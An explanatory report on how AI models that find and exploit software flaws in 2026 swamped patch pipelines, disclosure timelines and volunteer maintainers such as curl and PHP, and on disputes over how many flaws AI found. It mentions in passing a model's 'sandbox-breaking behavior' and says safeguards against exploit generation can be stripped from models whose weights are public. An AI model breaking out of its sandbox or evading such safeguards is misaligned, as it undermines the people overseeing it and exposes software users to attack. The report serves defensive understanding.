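# How cybersecurity teams respond when AI finds many software flaws at once: patch backlogs, disclosure timelines and preparation

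## How a software flaw gets from discovery to repair

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner did not permit, such as reading other people's files or shutting down a server remotely. Most large programs contain some. A program's maintainers can repair a flaw once they know about it, but the repair protects nobody until it is installed on the machines that run the program. Several groups, most of which do not work for one another, have to act before that happens, and the work can stall at every handover. In 2026, AI models made the first step, discovery, much faster.

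A mistake in software is not always a vulnerability. FFmpeg, a code library that most large video services rely on, acquired a small error in 2003. The error became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a reorganisation of the surrounding code allowed a specially built video file to crash the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model found it sixteen years later. A vulnerability does not always lead to an attack either, because an attacker also needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw. The research group Epoch AI treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate capabilities. Carlini and colleagues thought a functioning exploit for the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to build, and they did not consider the flaw critical.

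### From suspicion to fix

CVE-2026-5194, for example, was a 2026 flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that programs use to encrypt their traffic and check whom they are connected to. Billions of devices depend on the library. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that browsers and apps use to confirm a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw and built an exploit for it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). wolfSSL's developers had repaired it by late May.

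Finding a flaw of this kind used to take a specialist's time. Researchers read code line by line or use fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Carlini and colleagues instead gave the model a copy of a program, isolated from the internet, and essentially a one-sentence request. The model read the code, identified possible mistakes, ran the program to test for them and wrote up the results. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let a stranger crash machines over a network, along with several dozen other findings.

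A finding is a suspected flaw. Triage means checking whether it is real, how serious it is and who must deal with it. For open-source software, Anthropic gave most of this work to six outside security firms. The firms, or Anthropic's own staff, reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report. This takes skilled people, and if the finder skips it, the work falls to the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the software and writes its fixes, often unpaid.

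Some flaws are much quicker to confirm than others. When a program accesses memory it shouldn't, a standard checking tool catches the error as it happens, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors. Such a tool may not detect a mistake in a program's rules about whom to trust, in which case somebody has to work out what the program should have done.

Triage usually produces a severity score. Most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a password or a click by a user, and how much it would damage the secrecy of data, the correctness of data or the working of the service. A formula turns the answers into a number, with 7.0 and above counting as high and 9.0 and above as critical.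 The score rates the harm a flaw could do, whether or not anyone exploits it, so a flaw that has never been exploited can score well above one that criminals use every day.

The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. Under coordinated disclosure, the public learns of the flaw once a fix exists or a deadline has passed, by convention 90 days after the report. Before the report, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning the maintainer does not know of it and has had zero days to repair it. Operators (organisations that run the software) have no fix to install for a zero-day.

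Next, the maintainer has to understand the flaw, change the code without breaking the programs that depend on it, and test the result, often for several older versions. Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because that figure can only include flaws that had already been patched, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still open at the time. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

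### From fix to protected machine

Once the fix is ready, the maintainer releases a new version and usually publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. The advisory carries a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of disclosed flaws. The number consists of a year and a serial number and does not indicate how severe the flaw is. It lets maintainers, makers of scanning tools and a hospital's IT staff confirm that they mean the same flaw. Several hundred software companies and other bodies can assign these numbers. Some maintainers repair flaws without publishing an advisory, which Anthropic gave as one reason its own count of fixes was probably too low. An operator who works from lists of CVE numbers can easily miss such a repair.

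Attackers can also read the published advisory and compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainer changed. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, where N is the number of days since it became known. Carlini and colleagues define the term as a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched. An operator that has not installed the fix can be in more danger in the days after publication than in the years before it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

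Operators often cannot install the maintainer's release directly. Distributors such as Debian and Red Hat assemble thousands of open-source programs into an operating system, and their staff or volunteers must adapt each fix to the older versions they support, rebuild the program and test it. A fix to a library like wolfSSL takes even longer to reach users because manufacturers build the library into their own devices. Each manufacturer has to notice the new version, rebuild the device's software with it, test the result and send it to customers. Some manufacturers will have stopped supporting the device.

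By contrast, once a flaw in Google's Chrome browser is reported, there are few handovers at which the repair could stall. OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6-Cyber to find CVE-2026-15903, a high-severity flaw in the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's researchers validated the finding and reported it privately to Google (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Google pays staff to write Chrome's fixes and delivers them itself through automatic updates.

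The operator handles the last stage. Its staff first have to find out that they run the affected software, which is hard to tell when the flaw is in a library inside someone else's product. Then they test the update, get it approved and schedule the restart for a time when it will do little harm. The median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios that one attacker had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public, and that most companies' patch approval meetings do not convene that fast.

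Operators have reason to be cautious about updates, which can break things. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites press reports that suggest, but do not establish, a link between the outages and hurried patching. An operator that prefers to wait can apply a mitigation in the meantime, which makes an attack harder or less harmful without repairing the flaw. Examples include blocking outside access to the affected program and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

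### Three kinds of security team

The phrase "cybersecurity team" covers three jobs. Product security teams work for whoever makes the software. They receive and triage reports, make sure developers write a fix, and publish the advisory. In a small open-source project, the maintainer does all of this alone.

Vulnerability management teams work for operators. They track what software the organisation runs, compare it with new advisories, decide what to patch first and get the patches installed. They usually cannot repair a flaw themselves and depend on someone else for the fix. At companies that write much of their own software, as large banks do, the fix may have to come from inside the organisation. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

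Incident response teams investigate and contain break-ins and repair the damage. They may be employees of the victim or outside specialists. A patch fixes a flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in, so responders search the logs, disconnect machines, determine what the intruder took and rebuild systems they can no longer trust. Many break-ins start with a stolen password and involve no software flaw. The teams' workload therefore depends on the number of successful attacks, which does not necessarily rise with the number of flaws researchers discover.

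### What changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, instead of releasing it to the public, gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their software first (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as a main reason for the limited release. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the experiment was rerun. Mozilla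 had already fixed those flaws in the next version of the browser, so the experiment measured skill at building exploits, not at finding flaws.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and described it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* as a step up over earlier models, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and the ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning. Other developers were pursuing the same gains, and comparable models soon followed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same spring, with a more specialised version for defenders of critical infrastructure. In June Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse, and kept Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted,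 for vetted defenders. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold on the company's own risk scale. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

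By December 2026, anyone could use a model with this underlying ability, though the American developers blocked part of it. Claude Fable 5.2, current since November, refuses to generate exploits and passes such requests to a weaker model. Organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's own test. Results on published flaws can partly reflect memory rather than skill, as Carlini and colleagues had pointed out in April. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra also helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code at its launch, but would not create exploits.

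Blocks of this kind do not hold when a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are public, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the blocks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about level with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated networks built for testing attacks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Defenders with early access to such abilities had a head start of months.

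Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. By 13 November, the number of flaws publicly disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the figure for all of 2025, according to a count by The Register that Hendrix and Faler cite. AI also helps with the later stages. In three weeks that spring, companies used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in code they owned and could change without anyone else's permission. Elsewhere, a fix still has to wait until a volunteer has time, a distributor finishes testing or a hospital reaches its next maintenance window.

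## How many flaws AI has really found

Nobody has a reliable count of the vulnerabilities that AI has found. Published figures refer to different stages between discovery and repair, and even for a single project the largest figure can be sixty times the smallest. News reports can easily confuse these stages. Despite its title, Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that the total number of flaws discovered in popular technology products roughly doubled, whether or not AI found them.

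Counts of flaws found by AI can measure five different things: findings, vulnerabilities that a reviewer has confirmed, vulnerabilities that the finder has reported to the maintainer, published CVEs, and fixed vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as fixed once the maintainer has released a repair, even if operators have not installed it. The numbers usually fall from each stage to the next, but a stage can include flaws that were not in the previous one, because finders sometimes report unconfirmed flaws and maintainers sometimes fix flaws that never get a CVE.

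### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects stage by stage. The scan used Claude Mythos Preview and was part of the company's Project Glasswing. By 22 May 2026 it had produced 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at the six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

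From these figures Anthropic projected that the scan had already turned up nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. It applied the reviewers' rate to the whole group (6,202 × 0.624 is about 3,870), assuming that the 4,450 findings still waiting for review would be confirmed at the same rate. If the reviewers began with the most convincing findings, the true number is lower. On the other hand, the projection leaves out almost 17,000 findings that the model rated medium or low. In a later comparison that Anthropic published, the outside firms upgraded 38 of 438 such findings to high or critical.

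Maintainers had received reports of far fewer flaws. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical ones and had another 827 still to report. Only the model had rated the severity of about a third of the 530, because some maintainers had asked to receive findings without waiting for a review. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 and published advisories for 65 of those.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90-day disclosure window remained, so more fixes would follow. Anthropic was probably undercounting patches, because some fixes were released without an advisory. Maintainers were also short of time.

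Later figures allow a rough test of the first reason. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports across all severities by 22 May and knew of 97 fixes. The 90-day window for the last of those reports closed on 20 August. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cites Anthropic's own count of 421 fixes in early September. Even if all 421 were for reports sent by 22 May, which is unlikely, about three-quarters of those reports still had no known fix after the window closed. Timing therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Some of the reports will never lead to a fix, however, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of them without checking them, and some of those will have been wrong.

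Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

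Outsiders cannot check most of these partner figures. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco can patch its own products quietly, and the flaws never appear in Anthropic's public records. The partner figures are also easy to confuse with those from the open-source scan. The Cloud Security Alliance presents the 1,596 reports as part of the 10,000 serious flaws, but they come from the open-source scan and include many flaws that the model rated medium or low.

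### What the public ledger shows

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the open-source findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding, which stay secret until the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then recompute the hash from the details to confirm that Anthropic has not changed them.

Patrick Garrity audited this ledger in September 2026 for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and tools for deciding which flaws to patch. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 of them, about a tenth, were in the ledger. Anthropic had marked 202 entries as fixed and withdrawn 245. In 18 cases the maintainer had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity expected more such cases, because the longer a finding waits in a queue, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw.

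Garrity correctly calculated that 0.8% of the findings had led to a fix, but most of the findings were unchecked suspicions that no maintainer had seen. Much of the delay lay with Anthropic and its reviewers. The share of reports that led to a fix gives a better idea of how maintainers responded.

The audit also found that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity suspected that the model was rating severity generically, without the guidance a specialist would have given it. Anthropic (2026) explains on the ledger's accompanying dashboard that many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have access to when it rates a finding.

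The outside firms agreed with Claude's severity ratings far more often than the maintainers did. In the November version of the dashboard, they agreed that 1,373 of the 1,430 findings Claude rated high or critical belonged in that range, or 96%. That figure overstates Claude's accuracy because it covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws when it decides what to report. In May, when the figures covered everything the firms had assessed, they had upheld the high or critical rating for 69% of the flaws they judged real. Maintainers know better than outside reviewers whether anyone can reach faulty code in practice, although they also have some reason to play down flaws in their own work. By the maintainers' standard, the projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws would probably be much lower.

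By 2 November the scan had grown considerably. The table uses Anthropic's figures, except for the May totals for reports and fixes, which come from the Cloud Security Alliance.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 assessed (high and critical only) | 6,009 of 6,376 assessed |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
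| Public identifiers | 65 patched flaws with advisories (high and critical only) | 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, with some overlap |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic had reported, up from 6% in May. Nearly two-thirds of the reports, 3,225 of 5,087, had gone to maintainers without an independent check. The other 1,862 had passed through the outside firms, which had confirmed 6,009 findings. Some of the confirmed findings that went unreported were duplicates of known flaws, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also holds many confirmed flaws it has not had the capacity to report.

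The number of findings depends heavily on how much scanning someone will pay for. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, about 6,000 of them reviewed. Less than four weeks later, the company had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

The November dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total, and there is no reason to assume that it holds for the rest. It also counts a flaw as valid if somebody else had already reported it, or if the maintainer considers it real but does not intend to fix it. The rate therefore measures how often the model describes a real mistake in the code, not how often its reports are new and useful to a maintainer. Curl's maintainer, for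 example, rejected more than half of a batch of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a follow-up to Garrity's audit, reported 217 fixes, just 15 more than in September. Cornelißen compared that figure with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck had counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. VulnCheck's claim that fixes had stalled depends on the narrower count, since the dashboard shows 208 new fixes in the same two months. Garrity had already noticed the mismatch in September and wondered whether anyone at Anthropic was reviewing the ledger properly.

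The follow-up's criticism of duplicates was better supported. They rose from two to more than 1,650, over a fifth of the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the duplicates may have built up over more than the two months between audits. They are a reason not to add up different companies' findings as if each were a separate flaw.

Many of the 5,276 ledger entries left after duplicates and withdrawals are reports that no outside firm had checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which reported on the follow-up on 11 November, describes the entries as validated, unique vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when the article was published.

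VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this dispute. VulnCheck, which argues that raw counts mislead, sells help with choosing among flaws, and Anthropic sells the model that produced the counts. Readers can check VulnCheck's sums against the public ledger, and the dispute is mostly about which numbers to compare. Cornelißen, who runs a much smaller AI search for open-source flaws, reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. His team checks every finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce before sending a report. That takes time, and it is unclear whether anyone could do this for 38,000 findings.

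### What a CVE total measures

The public CVE list includes flaws found with or without AI. It gained roughly 40,000 CVEs in 2024 and 48,185 in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). The monthly number more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*. The Register's story on the year's 100,000th CVE used VulnCheck's count, which had reached 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *100.000 CVEs* that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning.

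VulnCheck's figures are hard to reconcile. Its audit of 9 November put the year's total at 93,450, almost 6,800 below its figure four days later. That difference is more than half of August's total. Unless an unusually large batch arrived that week, VulnCheck probably used different counting rules for the two figures. Either way, every count for 2026 is about twice the total for 2025.

The rise went well beyond the central forecasts. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for the year. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports a 90% confidence interval of 30,012 to 117,673, so 100,000 was within the range that FIRST considered plausible. In June FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000. By mid-November the actual total was about 50% above the June forecast.

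Reports of the June revision said that 6,420 more CVEs than expected had been published through April, 46.3% above the forecast. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, gives these figures beside the February median of 59,427 for the year, but the 46.3% comes from a comparison with a lower forecast of 43,757, used by the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin. The figures imply that about 20,300 CVEs were published in those four months. A third of the February median is 19,809, so the count was close to the February forecast.

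Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed the excess through April almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly expanded their work, not to software suddenly becoming less secure. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) names GitHub and VulnCheck as organisations that had expanded their cataloguing and entered old flaws that previously had no CVE number. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts GitHub's increase at 449% in a year. VulnCheck was also counting the total, so its own entries contributed to the rise it measured.

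Entering old flaws can raise the total even if nobody found new ones that year. FIRST observed that published CVEs often dip because the people who process them are on holiday or ill. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and many small programs that people generate with AI for a single task contain flaws that no register will ever list. Google also found that a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router firm Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures, so a change of practice at one company can affect the worldwide total.

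A flaw does not always get exactly one identifying number. Anthropic's dashboard lists four findings that each have two CVEs, in wolfSSL, FreeBSD, open62541 and FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. A single GitHub advisory for FreeRDP also covers three separate findings. A project that groups its fixes will appear to have fewer flaws than one that numbers each flaw separately, though its code may be no safer.

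*AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) approvingly quotes a commenter who overlooks these problems. The commenter wrote that the year was on pace for about 100,000 more bugs, some 26% on top of all those ever recorded, and treated this as the number found. But the register records when each entry was published. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found would count towards 2026 if it received a CVE that year, and so would an old flaw that a cataloguer only numbered then.

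FIRST argued in June that the increase mattered less than it seemed, because only a small share of the year's CVEs needed fast action and that share had held steady. Help Net Security adds that the work of patching these urgent flaws stays flat. Both can be true only while the total is not growing much. If the total doubles, the urgent share has to halve for the workload to stay flat. Trend Micro found that the share of CVEs rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew, which is some evidence of such a fall. But critical flaws are not always urgent, since attackers ignore many of them, and FIRST made its assessment before the large increases of the summer and autumn.

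### How much of the increase comes from AI

No register can directly show how many flaws AI has found, because a CVE entry doesn't have to name the tool that found the flaw. VulnCheck searches CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel for flaws credited to Anthropic. By 9 November it had found 442, about 0.5% of the year's CVEs. This is nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard, which covers only findings in the ledger. VulnCheck's count still leaves out any flaws that the Glasswing partners fixed without crediting Anthropic or without a CVE.

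AI's overall share could be large even though Anthropic's is small. Many researchers and companies now search code with AI tools, including models that anyone can buy. Josh Bressers, also of VulnCheck, told The Register that AI-assisted searching was driving most of the increase, as Cornelißen reports. This is an expert's judgment, and no published count of AI-found CVEs backs it up. The rise also began before Mythos Preview. Submissions to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE entries, grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first three months of 2026, they were a third higher than a year earlier.

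The dates suggest that the main cause of the increase changed during 2026. Expanded cataloguing accounts for most of the excess that Gamblin measured through April. Monthly disclosures then rose to more than 10,000 in July and August, the first months in which many flaws reported after the Mythos announcement would have reached the end of a 90-day window. AI is the most likely main cause of that later increase, but nobody has separated its effect from continued cataloguing and the general growth of software.

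Google's researchers concluded in the company's September report that people were using AI agents mostly to find medium- and high-risk vulnerabilities. They define high-risk flaws as those that attackers can exploit reliably and on a wide scale, with a direct effect on the target's security and no major obstacle. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, the AI-discovered flaws were also more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine from a distance.

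That difference may reflect how people use the models as much as what the models can do. Researchers tend to aim AI at widely used and exposed software, where a serious flaw is worth finding, and Anthropic's early experiments concentrated on memory errors, which often lead to remote code execution. One of Google's examples was CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an agent built by Hacktron AI found on its own. Google took it as evidence that agents find severe flaws when people direct them at critical targets. Attackers exploited that flaw, but a VulnCheck analysis covered by CyberScoop (2026) found that AI-discovered flaws as a group were no more likely to be exploited than others in the first half of the year. As more people run the same tools on less important code, the average AI-found flaw may well become less serious.

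## What limits the people who maintain software

A team's triage capacity is the number of reports it can finish assessing in a given time. It depends on how many people know the code well enough to judge a report, how many hours they have and how long each report takes. A minor flaw can take almost as long to assess as a serious one. Capacity doesn't grow when more reports arrive, so if a team can assess eight reports a week and receives ten, its backlog will grow by about a hundred in a year.

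Curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, has an estimated thirty billion installations and a handful of maintainers. Five of them came to the project's annual meeting in May, according to *curl up 2026 summary* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026). In 2024 curl received about nine security reports a month. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, and on 14 May it received 18 within 24 hours, according to *Daniel's week, May 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg had already been working 50 hours a week on curl. He was now working longer and spending almost all his days on security reports. He felt he had to keep pace because otherwise possible security holes would pile up unexamined.

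### The work on one report

When curl receives a report, a maintainer labels it for assessment. The label stays until the team has decided whether the report describes a vulnerability and how serious it is, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Just reading a report can take a while, because those written with AI are often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. Curl asks finders in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

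Next, the team has to reproduce the problem. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes this step for PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The team tests reports on whatever platform they require, such as Linux, macOS or Windows, using versions of PHP with built-in checks for memory errors. A crash that occurs only in one person's custom version is little evidence of a problem in the PHP that websites run. If the finder hasn't sent a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, the maintainers have to write one. They also need it to test the fix.

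A problem that maintainers can reproduce may still not be a vulnerability. They have to decide whether it crosses the project's security boundary, which separates what the software is meant to prevent from what its users are responsible for. For example, PHP's policy excludes harm done by malicious but valid PHP code, because PHP is meant to run valid code. It also excludes cases where a website's programmer passes unchecked input from visitors to a database. That can be a serious flaw in the website, but PHP's maintainers can't fix it.

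In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Most of the disagreement was about what counts as a vulnerability. Three of the other findings described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg reports a similar result in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs at all, and the patch suggested for the last one would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

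Maintainers also have to look for duplicates. Two reports can describe different crashes with the same cause, and somebody has to trace both to see that one fix is enough. Some of this work can be automated. In the mailing-list thread *Networking deletions for 7.1*, Gushchin (2026) described plans for Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews changes to the Linux kernel. Sashiko would keep a database of the older problems it finds, remove duplicates and sort the rest by the part of the kernel they affect.

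What an attacker could gain from a flaw determines its severity, so the team has to work that out before rating it. Daubois finds that reporters gloss over this more often than anything else. Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute* that curl's maintainers rate the flaw itself because they don't know how people use the program.

Then somebody has to write a fix that breaks nothing else, find out which version introduced the mistake and check whether the surrounding code contains similar mistakes. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl publishes a fix, many researchers give it to AI models to search for omissions and related mistakes, so an incomplete fix can soon lead to another report.

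The last step is to publish an advisory with a CVE number. PHP and curl can assign numbers to their own flaws, and curl does so with one automated request. Many other projects depend on GitHub, which hosts their code, to review the advisory and supply the number. According to Daubois, GitHub's queue has grown so long that some reviews take weeks. A maintainer with a finished fix must then wait or release it without a number, in which case operators who work from CVE lists can miss it.

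A project can avoid GitHub's queue by becoming a numbering authority. Stenberg calls the role low-maintenance, but curl already had a process for handling reports when it took the role on, and a volunteer who maintains a small library alone may not have one.

### Fifteen CVEs and 106 closed reports

Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports, about one a day and seven for every CVE. Each closed report duplicated something already in the queue, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability. The share of reports that describe real flaws may be higher than these figures suggest, since a duplicate can describe a real flaw. Daubois does not give the size of the team's backlog.

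A report can leave work to do even after it is closed. Some of the 106 reports described ordinary bugs or places where PHP could be more robust. The PHP Foundation, which pays for part of the language's development, recently added a developer to a separate team to work on these repairs.

Daubois writes that unedited AI output describing a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long to rule out as a real bug takes to confirm. A maintainer can confirm a bug by seeing it happen once. When the crash doesn't appear, the report may be wrong, or the maintainer may have the wrong version, operating system or settings. The maintainer has to try the plausible combinations of these and read the code before closing the report, since closing a true one would leave users exposed. A real bug still takes more work in total, because after triage it needs a fix, a test and an advisory.

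The PHP team uses AI to shorten triage. OpenAI gave it access to Daybreak Red, the highest tier of a programme for approved defenders. The model traces a finder's demonstration of a flaw through PHP's code and checks whether the claimed harm is possible. It also groups reports that have the same cause and suggests which to read first. The team also had access to Claude Mythos earlier in the year.

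People still make every decision. A team member reads each report, tries to reproduce it and checks it against the policy before giving a verdict. People also set the severity, and they write or review every patch. AI can therefore raise the team's capacity only by reducing the time a person spends on each report. Daubois doesn't say how much time AI saves, but the team still had a backlog in October.

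### Poor reports and too many good ones

In January 2026 curl's main problem was poor reports. The project had a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine flaws. According to The Stack, the bounty had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities over the years and cost just over $100,000, or a little over $1,100 per flaw. AI let people send plausible reports with almost no effort in the hope of a reward. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes Stenberg on seven reports received within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but after a good deal of work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability.

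The Linux news site LWN recounts that Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. At the end of January, curl stopped paying for reports, mainly to remove the incentive to send badly researched ones.

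By spring, curl had almost stopped receiving reports of invented flaws, according to Stenberg. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI models also improved over the same months. The number of reports kept rising even though curl no longer paid for them. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, says 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Many of the others described genuine bugs that didn't affect security. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Its all-time total in May had been 188.

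Measures against poor reports do little about this. A rule that every report must describe a real problem would have let through 41 of the 45 findings in Anthropic's November batch, though only five were vulnerabilities. Many recent reports concern combinations of options that hardly anyone would use. Delaying these fixes does users little harm, but maintainers still have to read each report to know that.

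In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) then announced that curl would ignore vulnerability reports throughout July, except those from customers with paid support contracts. The project also postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) described relief within days. The maintainers rested, reviewed proposed features and returned to parts of the code they had neglected. He knew of only one report sent anyway, to his private address.

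The CVE programme's rules require numbering authorities to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg decided to rely on the body above curl in the programme to assign a number if an emergency arose during the pause, but none did. When the pause ended, he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it, but he thought it unlikely. He also belongs to other projects' security teams, which had not paused and were receiving reports at nearly the same rate as before. The month off gave curl's key maintainers a rest, but in October he again described them as overloaded.

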